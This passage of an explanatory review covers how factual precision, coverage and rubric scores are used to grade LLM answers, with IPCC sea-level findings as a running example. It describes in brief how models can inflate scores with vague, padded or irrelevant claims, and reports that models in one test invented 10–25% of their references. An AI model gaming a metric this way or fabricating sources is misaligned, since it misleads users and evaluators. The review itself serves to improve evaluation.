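If a passage supports a claim, it also supports any vaguer claim that follows from it. A passage that projects a sea-level rise of 0.63–1.01 m supports "more than half a metre" and "the sea will rise", but a passage that says only that the sea will rise supports neither the range nor "more than half a metre". A model can therefore replace every claim in an answer with a vaguer one that follows from it without lowering the answer's factual precision, as long as the checker makes no mistakes.

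*Core* (2024), which introduced the CORE filter, warns that vague claims that are trivially true for the subject raise factual precision, just as repetition does. Models can become vaguer without anyone intending it. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two people rated how detailed some models' answers were, ignoring whether they were true. Models trained further to make them more factual still gave some details, but their answers were vaguer overall than the original models'.

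Irrelevant claims have a similar effect. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that VeriScore credits supported claims even when they are irrelevant to the question. For methods that produce long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and by 11–15 points on a set of general instructions.

Vagueness isn't always a fault. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a program that makes a detail less specific when the model is unsure of it, and criticises earlier researchers for telling raters simply to prefer specific answers. The IPCC similarly gives a range instead of a single figure when the evidence doesn't justify more precision.

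### Well-written answers with too little in them

The fullest attempt to measure these qualities in climate answers, made in 2023, is *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024). It tested seven models on 300 questions. Of these, 100 came from popular Google searches and 100 from the myths listed on Skeptical Science, and GPT-4 wrote the other 100 from Wikipedia paragraphs. Each model had to answer in three or four sentences.

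Three raters scored each answer. They came from a pool of 32 people who had degrees in climate-related fields and had passed an admission test. They scored the answer from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, four about presentation and four about content. Anyone who gave a score of 1 or 2 had to choose a reason, such as "too vague".

The raters also had help from GPT-4. For each answer, it picked out one to three key points, named a Wikipedia article that should support them, and selected the three most relevant paragraphs for each point. It used these paragraphs to write a short criticism of the answer's content on each dimension, which the raters could accept or ignore. It criticised the presentation without using the paragraphs. A separate group who had never seen such criticisms rated GPT-4's answers.

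| Dimension | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Falcon-180B | GPT-4, rated without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.54 | 4.35 | 4.36 | 4.45 |
| Clarity | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.39 | 4.57 |
| Correct language | 4.58 | 4.38 | 4.41 | 4.74 |
| Tone | 3.06 | 3.26 | 3.37 | 4.35 |
| Accuracy | 3.48 | 3.67 | 3.81 | 4.49 |
| Specificity | 2.71 | 3.13 | 3.15 | 4.41 |
| Completeness | 2.26 | 2.61 | 2.73 | 4.32 |
| Uncertainty | 2.05 | 2.21 | 2.55 | 3.38 |

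Raters who had AI help found the answers well written but short of content. The specificity score covered both irrelevance and vagueness, but raters complained far more often about vagueness. Depending on the model, they ticked "too vague" in 36–58% of ratings and "not enough detail" in 52–80%. In one typical answer, a model correctly said that we aren't heading for an ice age, then used much of its space on heatwaves, rainfall and rising seas. The limit of three or four sentences must have lowered the scores for completeness, but the models also wasted some of the space they had.

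The last column makes the low scores harder to interpret. Without AI help, raters gave the same model 4.41 for specificity instead of 3.13. To find out whether the criticisms pointed to real faults, Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers, each with one planted fault. A majority of the three raters found 23 of the faults with AI help and 18 without it. The help probably reveals real problems, but this test couldn't show how often it leads raters to mark down a good answer. That seems to be a risk, because the prompt told GPT-4 to express disagreement unless it fully agreed that the answer was good. Using the scores to compare models is safer than treating 3.13 as a measure of how specific GPT-4 was.

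The raters also disagreed about vagueness, mostly about whether an answer was vague enough to mark down. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between −0.02 and 0.21 for "too vague". Among low ratings alone it was 0.37–0.83, so raters who marked an answer down for specificity often agreed that vagueness was the reason.

### Does support go with quality?

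Bulian and colleagues also asked raters whether the Wikipedia paragraphs supported each key point in GPT-4's answers. This support had practically no correlation with the raters' four content scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.03 for accuracy, −0.06 for specificity, −0.02 for completeness and 0.002 for uncertainty.

This result is weaker than it looks. Of the 230 answers in the comparison, the paragraphs fully supported only 16, partly supported 90 and didn't support 124. GPT-4 had picked only one article for each answer, so many key points probably lacked support because the evidence was elsewhere. Raters' scores for individual answers also varied a lot, and errors in either measure push a correlation towards zero. With a better search and a better reference, the comparison might well show some correlation, at least with accuracy.

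Some individual answers are more convincing. Wikipedia fully supported GPT-4's answer about when the public became aware of carbon dioxide's effect on the climate, but the raters gave that answer an average of 1.6 for completeness. Another answer, which said a natural cycle in the Pacific isn't the cause of global warming, had no support in the chosen paragraphs but scored a perfect 5 for specificity.

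### What newer models have changed

Newer models have long since replaced all seven that Bulian and colleagues tested. Some of the same researchers later built a harder test, *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), which used real questions from ChatClimate's logs and allowed answers of about 500 words. Climate scientists, several of whom had held lead roles in IPCC reports, edited the grading instructions for each question. On knowledge and presentation, the scientists preferred answers from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answers that people with climate expertise had put together with a weaker model's help. Lack of detail is evidently a much smaller problem than in 2023, though the longer limit must account for some of the improvement.

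Intent is still a problem. Huebscher and colleagues found some questions so unclear that it was hard to tell what the asker meant. They call this kind of grading often ill-defined because the audience is unknown. An informal summary of the grader's comments listed depth as a strength of Claude Opus 4.1 and interpreting the question as a weakness, and the reverse for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Gemini model wrote both the comments and the summary, so this is only weak evidence that the two skills are separate.

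*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It studies research agents, which are programs that search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. Wen and colleagues first looked at how three junior researchers rewrote their questions after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 cases, the new question added something the first had lacked. Of those first questions, 45% lacked the scope, such as the period, place or population, 37% lacked a precise term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, with some lacking more than one of these. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from complete test questions, for example by replacing the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers".

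Each agent's answer was graded against the complete question, which the agent hadn't seen. Removing the question's scope or making a term vague significantly lowered the scores for most agents and sets of questions. But the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them didn't change significantly. Checking only the citations would therefore not have revealed that the agents were often answering a different question from the one the researcher had in mind.

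### Stating the context with the question

The simplest remedy is to tell the grader what the person wanted. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding imagined follow-up questions and answers to the original question. If someone asks "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that they were asked whether they have high blood pressure and said yes. Language models wrote up to ten of these exchanges for each of 1,881 questions. People who reviewed a sample considered about three quarters of the follow-up questions important.

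Malaviya and colleagues then asked people and models to choose the better of two answers. With context, human judges agreed with the majority about 3–9 percentage points more often, though only the largest of these gains was statistically significant. Model judges improved by about 3–11 points. Both groups also relied less on style when explaining their choices.

Context also reversed one ranking. Without it, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties. When the judges saw the context and the models used it to write new answers, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. When only the judges saw the context and they rated the original answers, Gemini stayed ahead. For the human judges, the reversal therefore mainly shows that GPT-4o used the extra information better, not that the first verdict was wrong.

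For the sea-level question, the context could be "global average, very high emissions, measured from 1995–2014". The checker would then know which range in B.5.3 to use, and most of the disagreement between strict and lenient judges about "about 1 metre" would disappear. Test-makers often leave out such details. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a model to flag questions with missing context in widely used test sets. It flagged from 16% to over 50% of the questions, depending on the set. Models scored higher after Huang and colleagues rewrote these questions to fit the answers already marked as correct. They treat the gain as an upper bound, since a rewriter who knows the expected answer can remove more doubt than a real person would.

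The weakness of this remedy is that someone has to invent the context. If a test presents every sea-level question as coming from a student, a model could score very well and still be of little use to engineers.

### Accepting several levels of detail

Another approach is to accept answers at several levels of detail but give more credit for the more specific ones. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, introduced a test called GRANOLA with 12,452 short factual questions. Each has a list of correct answers, running from the most to the least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list, and it also gets a score for how informative it is:

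informativeness = *e*^(−*λ* × (*i* − 1))

Here *i* is the position of the most specific entry that the answer matches, and *λ* sets how quickly the credit falls. An answer that matches nothing gets zero. For sea level under very high emissions, the list might be "0.63–1.01 m", "more than half a metre" and "it will rise". If *λ* is 0.7, these answers score 1, 0.50 and 0.25, so "it will rise" no longer earns full marks.

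Yona and colleagues found that accepting less specific answers raised the accuracy of PaLM 2, a Google model, by only about five points when they tested it in the ordinary way. The model tended to give a detailed answer even when the detail was wrong. ChatGPT did the same when asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, giving three different dates in 1958. Yona and colleagues therefore had a program collect several answers from PaLM 2 and report only what the answers had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". With this method, accepting less specific answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. A test that accepted only full dates would have missed most of this knowledge.

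GRANOLA suits short answers with one obvious order from specific to general, such as a town, its county and its country. An answer about sea level can be specific about the date and vague about the place, so there may be no single order. Yona and colleagues also point out that vague answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could say "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian.

Automatic graders may also have trouble with the verdicts in the middle of the list. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes running four graders twice on the same answers. Their decisions about whether an answer was correct were fairly stable, but verdicts such as "partial" or "coarser than the reference" changed much more often between runs. Adding levels of credit can therefore make the score less repeatable.

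*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) only ranks answers, so it doesn't need to set *λ*. A correct answer ranks above declining to answer, which ranks above a wrong answer, and the more specific of two correct answers ranks higher. If someone asks who wrote a book, this rule ranks "an author" above "I don't know", which seems too generous. The researchers therefore also compare a model's answers with generic ones like this, to see how much information the model has added.

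### Grading each reading, or asking the user

If a question has a few distinct meanings, a checker can grade the answer separately for each one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a judge model an ambiguous question, one stated interpretation and an answer, and has it score the answer from 0 to 10, with a heavy penalty for leaving out what that interpretation requires. An answer that lists the global ranges for all four emissions scenarios might get 10 if the person meant the global average and 3 if they meant their own coast.

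Publishing those two scores separately is better than averaging them. Averaging requires guessing how many people mean each thing, and it favours long answers that cover every possibility. The number of grades also grows quickly with the number of meanings. In a sample of 575 ambiguous questions used in *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), each question had 4.3 meanings on average.

A model could avoid the guesswork by asking "Which coast do you mean?", but Su and Cardie found that models rarely do. Most of the ten models they tested could recognise an ambiguous question fairly well when asked to look for ambiguity, although they also saw it in many clear questions. Without that instruction, they nearly always just answered, and even the Claude models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant passages made the models ask even less, which is worrying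 for chatbots that look up IPCC text before they answer.

Those were old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), newer models did simulated office tasks with missing details and had a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. But asking more questions isn't necessarily better. On similar tasks in *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything.

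Ordinary claim checking can't grade a clarifying question, because the question contains no claims. A tool has to either skip such replies, as FActScore does when a model declines to answer, or give them zero. This choice can greatly change a model's score. For a training method called FAITH, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports an average precision of 10% on general instructions when replies without claims count as zero, and 78% when they are left out.

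Grading a clarifying question fairly requires continuing the conversation after it is asked. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a method that starts with a complete request, hides some of the details from the model and gives a simulated user the full version. A question's value is how much the user's reply is expected to improve the final result, so asking which coast someone means is worth far more than asking whether they prefer metres or feet.

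The final answer still needs its own grade, since a model may ask a good question and then use the reply poorly. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a detector to tell models when to ask. It identified incomplete requests far better than chance, but using it didn't reliably produce better results than letting the models answer normally. They conclude that the remaining difficulty is mostly in how models use a clarification.

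Stating an assumption is quicker than asking, and a checker can grade the answer against the interpretation it states. But if the assumption is wrong, the asker still gets the wrong report. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers in which the agent hadn't noticed anything missing. This doesn't prove that stating an assumption does harm, because the agents may have noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill.

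### Weighting claims by what they rule out

Counting claims equally can hide an error in the most important one. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracks factual precision from the beginning of an answer to the end. When the key information is wrong, precision starts low and then climbs as the model adds correct background. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives each claim a weight for its importance and calculates

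weighted precision = weight of supported claims ÷ weight of all claims

The weight could instead reflect how much a claim rules out. One way is to estimate the probability *p* that a reader would have given the claim beforehand, and set the weight to log₂(1/*p*). If a reader was already 95% sure that the sea would rise, that claim has a weight of 0.07. If the same reader thought there was a 20% chance that the projection under very high emissions was 0.63–1.01 m, that claim has a weight of 2.3, about thirty times as much.

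Weights like these work well against padding. Suppose the figure of a metre in the original sea-level answer has a weight of 2, and the explanation and the claim of certainty have a weight of 1 each. Only the explanation has support, so weighted precision is 25%. Adding three facts that the reader was 99% sure of, such as that Greenland has an ice sheet, raises it only to 26%. With equal weights, the same three facts doubled the score.

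Weighting the claims doesn't fix vagueness. "The sea will rise" still scores 100% because it is the only claim in the answer, so its weight is both the numerator and the denominator of the score. To penalise vagueness, the checker also has to report the total weight of the supported claims, which here is 0.07. It should list the unsupported claims as well, or a model could raise its total by making many bold guesses.

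A claim can also rule out a lot and still be useless. Hardly anyone could guess that the first draft of the IPCC volume received 23,462 comments, but a person asking about sea level doesn't need to know it. The checker would have to drop irrelevant claims first, which again requires knowing what the person wanted. The probabilities also depend on the reader, since an oceanographer may already know everything in B.5.3 and a child may not know that the sea is rising.

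### The part that no reference can settle

A reference assessment can determine how specific an answer should be. B.5.3 gives a range for each scenario, so "0.82 m" is too precise, and "it will rise" leaves out available detail. It also shows which conditions change the figure, so a checker can tell when an answer omits one.

We can't tell from the IPCC report which of those details a particular person needed, or how many marks an answer should lose for omitting one. Even a detailed marking scheme may not settle how large the deduction should be. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points, although they agreed that the candidate had reached the right conclusions. The candidate had applied the relevant section of the law without citing its number. One examiner considered this decisive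 and the other two considered it a smaller fault, and the marking rules allowed both views.

Evaluators have to decide who the answer is for and what it must include, preferably before they see any answers. They can write the decision into the question as context or into the grader's rubric. They should publish it with the scores, since a model that does well on questions from students may do badly when engineers ask the same questions.

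## How can a checker notice what an answer leaves out?

Suppose a model corrects the sea-level answer to read, "Under very high emissions, the sea will probably rise by 0.63–1.01 metres by 2100, measured from its 1995–2014 level. Scientists have medium confidence in this range." Paragraph B.5.3 supports every claim, so factual precision is 100%. But the answer leaves out the other three emissions scenarios, including very low emissions, under which the sea would probably rise by only 0.28–0.55 metres. Without that comparison, a reader could easily conclude that cutting emissions makes no difference.

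Checking claims one by one can't reveal this gap, because every step starts from the answer's text. Extraction lists the answer's claims, and retrieval looks for passages about those claims. Even if the search returns B.5.3 with all four ranges, the judge only decides whether that paragraph supports the claim.

To find omissions, a checker needs a separate account of what a good answer should say. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of that material the answer contains.

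In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions and then rewrote each answer without its most important information. For example, when asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, it first named the Apache. The rewritten answer described his resistance to military campaigns but did not name the tribe. The rewriting removed about a third of the claims, but the average FActScore on the open-ended questions hardly changed, from 83.62% for the full answers to 83.58% for the rewritten ones.

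Coverage did fall, from 24% to 19%. To measure it, a model used source documents to list "nuggets", points that a good answer should contain, and marked those it considered vital. Flagging every answer that lacked a vital nugget would have been almost useless on open-ended questions, because it would have flagged 91% of the rewritten answers and 87% of the full ones.

### Counting supported claims

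The simplest measure of coverage, F1@K, uses a target number of supported claims instead of a list of expected points. The developers of SAFE introduced it in 2024 along with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers, and VeriScore later adopted it. F1@K is the harmonic mean of factual precision, *S* ÷ (*S* + *N*), and recall, min(*S* ÷ *K*, 1), where *S* and *N* are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims and *K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. He and colleagues explain that SAFE's developers settled for a number because it is usually impossible to list everything an ideal long answer should say.

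The choice of *K* can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a short answer has 9 supported claims and 1 unsupported claim (90% precision), while a long one has 24 supported and 16 unsupported (60% precision).

| *K* | F1@K of the short answer | F1@K of the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The short answer is better if *K* is below 14, and the long one is better if *K* is above 14. Neither the question nor the reference determines which value is right. Adding a few wordy models to the test can raise the median that Song and colleagues use, which lowers the score of an answer that hasn't changed. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) call this kind of target brittle, because the right number of facts also depends on the question and on how much detail the person wants. In the tasks where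 models had to include every claim on a list, He and colleagues avoided the problem by setting *K* to the length of the list.

F1@K also doesn't depend on which facts the answer contains, so padding about ice sheets counts as much as the missing emissions scenarios would. A low score doesn't show what the writer should add.

### Taking the expected points from the reference

A reference assessment can supply a list of the points that a good answer should make. The checker searches the assessment using the question instead of the answer's claims, extracts these points, and looks for each one in the answer. The idea is older than chatbots. According to *CoverageBench* (2026), organisers of automatic summarisation competitions first compared each summary with one written by a person. They later adopted the "pyramid" method, which breaks the content of an ideal summary into small units and counts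 how many of them a summary contains.

Samarinas and colleagues applied this approach to chatbot answers in 2025 with ICAT, which combines a check of the claims with coverage of subtopics. *Plan-and-Refine* (2025) describes its three versions. In the first, people list the subtopics for each question and mark which documents cover them. In the second, a model marks the documents instead, and in the third, the model also lists the subtopics. The third version is the easiest to apply to new questions, but a model that omits emissions from its answer may also omit them from its list of subtopics. Subtopics are also broad, so an answer might get credit for covering emissions with only the statement "the rise depends on emissions" and no ranges.

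*Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) uses a stricter standard. Its method splits the question into smaller ones, and a judge model decides whether the answer's claims together contain everything needed for a complete, specific reply to each. If one of the smaller questions were "How does the rise differ between emissions scenarios?", the corrected sea-level answer would fail on that question.

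Other methods list individual facts. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, start from a set of background texts, remove what is irrelevant to the question and calculate

coverage = expected facts in the answer ÷ all expected facts

Researchers have compared three ways of finding facts that an answer leaves out. The most laborious is to split the answer and the reference texts into claims and test which claims entail which. With 20 claims in the answer and 100 in the texts, this takes 13,900 comparisons. Another is to write questions about the texts, answer them from each text and from the model's answer, and compare the results. The simplest is to give one model the original question, the texts and the answer, and have it list what the answer covers and misses.

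People reviewed 50 examples and found that the simplest method produced fully correct lists for 88%, the method using questions for 66% and the entailment method for 48%. Dejl and colleagues think the entailment method did worst because it compares claims without their context. The simplest method's performance depended more on which model ran it, and with long texts it sometimes failed to recognise the same fact worded differently. That could be a serious weakness with the 152-page chapter on oceans, ice and sea level.

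Coverage also depends on how finely the checker divides the reference, just as precision depends on how finely it divides the answer. Dejl and colleagues scored the same gpt-oss-120b answers at 71% with a question-based method and 83% with the simplest method.

Jafari and colleagues give the facts different weights. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 on how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the subject. The program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, combines them into one weight, and uses the weights to calculate coverage the same way as weighted precision.

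Their results show how much a coverage score depends on the list of expected facts. With equal weights, the best of six fairly small models covered only 11% of the expected facts in biographies. But the evidence from the search supported only 6–14% of the models' own claims, far less than Min and colleagues found when people checked biographies against Wikipedia. The search probably found too little evidence to judge either precision or coverage well.

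A list drawn from B.5.3 could have eight points: that the sea will keep rising, that the amount depends on emissions, the four ranges, the medium confidence in them, and the warning that a rise approaching 2 m can't be excluded. The corrected answer makes three of these points, if "will probably rise" counts as the first, so its coverage is 38%. A list of every relevant fact in the sea-level chapter would have hundreds of points, and no sensible answer could score well against it. The Summary for Policymakers seems a better source for the list, because its authors and the government delegates have already decided which findings matter most.

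### CLINB and its rubrics

The other solution is for people who know the subject to decide what each answer needs. They record the decision in a rubric, a list written for one question of what a good answer must contain and avoid. CLINB, the climate test by Huebscher and colleagues, is the most thorough example on climate questions. Its rubrics came out of a long process involving three groups of people:

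- Six senior academics, five of them climate scientists and one a specialist in climate finance, chose the questions and finished the rubrics.
- Forty "experts", mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, wrote and compared answers.
- Seventeen "advocates", volunteers who run public workshops about IPCC reports, did the same.

The senior scientists picked questions from the logs of ChatClimate, about 30 on each of six topics. They considered 29% of the questions open, meaning researchers still actively debate them. For each question, members of the other two groups prepared at least three answers with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model also wrote its own answer and one that merged the rest, for a total of 1,330 answers.

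The experts and advocates then compared the answers in pairs, giving 8,654 preferences, and explained their choices. The preferences were often circular, with one answer preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, so Huebscher and colleagues didn't treat the most popular answer as the standard. For a question about the climate model CESM1, the answer with the most votes named the wrong version of the model's atmospheric component. Some raters had mentioned this mistake in their comments, so the rubric included technical accuracy as a separate criterion.

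Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric from the answers, preferences and comments. A rubric has a "cheat sheet" of essential points and common mistakes, followed by criteria for 9–10 points, 7–8 points and so on. The senior scientists then corrected the drafts. For example, the draft for a question about limiting warming had left out "overshoot" scenarios, in which the temperature passes the target before coming back down. But most corrections were minor, and using the uncorrected drafts barely changed the models' final ratings.

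Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge model. Given a question, its rubric and two answers, it chose the better answer. It made each comparison six times, three with the answers in each order, to limit any bias towards the answer it read first. Huebscher and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one. Experts judged 1,976 of the same comparisons, and the senior scientists judged 72 on which the judge model and the experts had disagreed.

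| Source of the answers | Judge model | Experts | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| People helped by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

Only the order can be compared between columns, because the judge model also rated two weaker models. The judge model ranked GPT-5 first, but the experts ranked it last. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the experts had grown used to Gemini's style while preparing answers and disliked GPT-5's terse, mathematical style. GPT-5 also provided no images, and the experts valued images more than the senior scientists did.

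The senior scientists' ranking is close to the judge model's, but this is fairly weak support for the judge model. Their ratings have margins of error of more than 100 points in each direction. They had also finished the rubrics that the judge model used, so they probably looked for many of the same things.

They didn't always agree with the judge model either. On a question about the best data and tools for modelling climate risk, they preferred a model's answer for its clarity and style, while the judge model preferred an answer that an expert had prepared with Gemini. On one criterion, acknowledging uncertainties and other difficulties, the judge model gave the expert's answer 9.5 out of 10 and the model's answer 5, because the model's answer mentioned uncertainty only briefly at the end. Checking claims could not have found this fault. However, the expert's answer named neither of the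 two disclosure frameworks that the rubric gives as examples.

### Right content, no source

CLINB also required a working link for every piece of evidence. The models had no search tool, so they had to cite sources from memory, and 10–25% of their references were invented. The program couldn't open as many as half of the sources, often because of paywalls. For those sources, it could confirm that a link was real but not check whether the page supported the claim.

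The judge model had instructions to treat any claim without a valid reference as missing. But when it had a rubric, it often gave high marks to unsourced statements that matched the rubric. It followed the instructions more strictly without one. Finding the content a rubric lists can evidently make a judge less likely to check where that content came from. Bulian and colleagues' test had the opposite weakness, since support from Wikipedia revealed almost nothing about completeness. A checker that has to measure both sourcing and completeness should test them separately.

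### Rubrics in medicine

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubrics to conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria. Most of the 5,000 conversations came from language models, whereas CLINB used questions from real people. HealthBench also grades each answer on its own instead of comparing two. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. One criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another takes away 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

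A rubric of this kind for the sea-level question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Original answer | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the rise depends on emissions | 8 | no | no |
| Gives a range for high emissions | 4 | no | yes |
| Gives a range for low emissions | 4 | no | no |
| Explains why the sea is rising | 4 | yes | no |
| Presents a single figure as certain | −6 | yes | no |

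The original answer scores −2 out of 20. The corrected answer scores 4, although everything in it has support. The model's developers can also use the rubric to see what to add.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Across 3,611 health questions, the summaries earned 54% of the accuracy points but only 22% of the completeness points, which cover the steps, caveats and warning signs that doctors expect. Some omissions are unsurprising, because the summaries averaged 283 words and weren't written for HealthBench. A summary's accuracy was unrelated to how many of its statements the cited pages supported.

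GPT-4.1 did the grading. On a sample of 3,000 criteria that doctors had also graded, its grades agreed with theirs slightly more than the doctors' grades agreed with one another (0.71 versus 0.68 on a version of F1). However, the doctors often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so rubrics can also reward padding. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports scores on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. This benchmark adjusts scores for length.

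Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, tried to find out how much coverage is enough. They wrote exactly 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, then had doctors answer 285 of the cases. Other doctors graded these answers and found that they met 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average. Zheng and colleagues therefore give an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10, and more credit for each further criterion:

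credit = max(0, criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

An answer that meets 9 criteria scores 0, and one that meets 20 scores 52%. The eleven models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, met 40–52% of the criteria on average but scored 18–33% with the threshold applied.

This doesn't show that the models gave better answers than the doctors, who met 34% of the criteria. Different graders assessed the two groups, and all the criteria count equally, so a model can gain as much from a minor detail as from a warning about a dangerous drug. The doctors may have scored low mostly because a rubric with 30 criteria includes more than a practising doctor would consider worth saying, so low coverage of a long list isn't necessarily a fault.

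### Where the criteria come from

A rubric can be wrong or badly suited to the people who use it. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) describes how doctors adapted HealthBench for Japan. In the rubric for a 50-year-old's question about screening, two criteria gave 7 points each for listing tests for other conditions and for general lifestyle advice, while four others penalised straying from the question. A doctor rewrote the two 7-point criteria and changed one to match Japanese screening practice. A language model helped find contradictions like this, but only the doctors noticed criteria that were redundant or too specific.

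*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its criteria have no formal link to medical evidence, so nobody can tell whether a "correct" answer matches a guideline or one doctor's preference. *GAPS* instead generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to guidelines as well as doctors' opinions, and argue that tests should make more use of what happened to patients after treatment. Their objection is reasonable for a test of whether a model can improve on current practice, but a guideline is the right source for a checker that compares answers with what experts have agreed.

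Rubrics also tend to fit the answers they came from. When Huebscher and colleagues removed the question-specific rubrics from the judge model's instructions, the top four models kept their order, and the main change was that the answers people had prepared with Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth place to last. The rubrics were based on answers of that kind, so they helped the judge model tell weaker answers apart but did little for newer models with different strengths and mistakes. Huebscher and colleagues conclude that rubrics need regular updates as models improve. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, each rubric also started from a single doctor's answer, but doctors then revised or removed criteria that fitted that answer too closely.

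The same claim-checking program can check answers about glaciers, crop yields or sea level without anyone writing new criteria, and it can catch mistakes that nobody predicted. A rubric penalises only the errors its writers thought of, so an answer that meets every positive criterion in the sea-level rubric and adds that Greenland has no ice still gets full marks. But claim checking misses omissions like the one in the corrected sea-level answer.

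It seems best to use both and to draft the rubric from the reference before anyone collects answers. Experts can then remove what an ordinary asker doesn't need and add mistakes they have seen models make, though their time is expensive. Each criterion should cite the paragraph it came from, so evaluators can find the criteria that need changing when the IPCC publishes a new report. The two scores should stay separate. The corrected sea-level answer would score 100% for precision and 20% on the rubric, so the model's developers would know to keep what it wrote and add the other scenarios.

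## What if the reference is silent, out of date or disputed?

The corrected sea-level answer scores 100% for precision partly because the IPCC has a finding on every claim in it. If the answer added that insurers will stop covering low-lying houses by 2050, the physical-science volume would probably neither support nor contradict that claim, which might still be true. An IPCC finding may also be older than the best evidence, or another group of experts may have reached a different conclusion.

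### When the reference has no finding

Many tools group claims the reference doesn't settle with claims it contradicts. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) kept the two apart in *LLMpedia*. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and checked its claims against Wikipedia. On subjects with a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%.

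These results allow two very different scores. Factual precision, which includes the unsettled claims in the total, is 68%. Leaving them out gives

precision on settled claims = supported claims ÷ (supported claims + contradicted claims)

which is about 98%. Saeed and Razniewski compare the 68% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and attribute the gap to claims that nobody could verify. But every MMLU question has an answer on file, so the 98% seems the fairer comparison. The two measures are closer when fewer claims are unsettled. In a smaller test of 500 articles, where only 6% were, the two scores were 89.5% and 94.7%.

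The choice of formula can also change which model looks better, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 12 | 14 |
| Contradicted claims | 0 | 5 |
| Unsettled claims | 8 | 1 |
| Score if unsettled claims count as wrong | 60% | 70% |
| Score if they earn a quarter of a point | 70% | 71% |
| Score if they don't count | 100% | 74% |

The quarter point comes from *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system for grading research reports. The system gives a claim 0.25 if the checker can't open the cited source, and 0 if the checker can read the source but the source doesn't support the claim. Applying this rule to all unsettled claims makes the two models look almost equal, although the reference contradicts five of B's claims and none of A's.

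Counting unsettled claims as wrong penalises a model for the limits of the reference, but leaving them out rewards it for writing things that nobody can check. It's therefore better to publish the shares of supported, contradicted and unsettled claims, though the contradicted share may need a check by hand. When a person reviewed 99 of the *LLMpedia* verdicts, 33 of each kind, they classed only 24 of the claims as contradicted.

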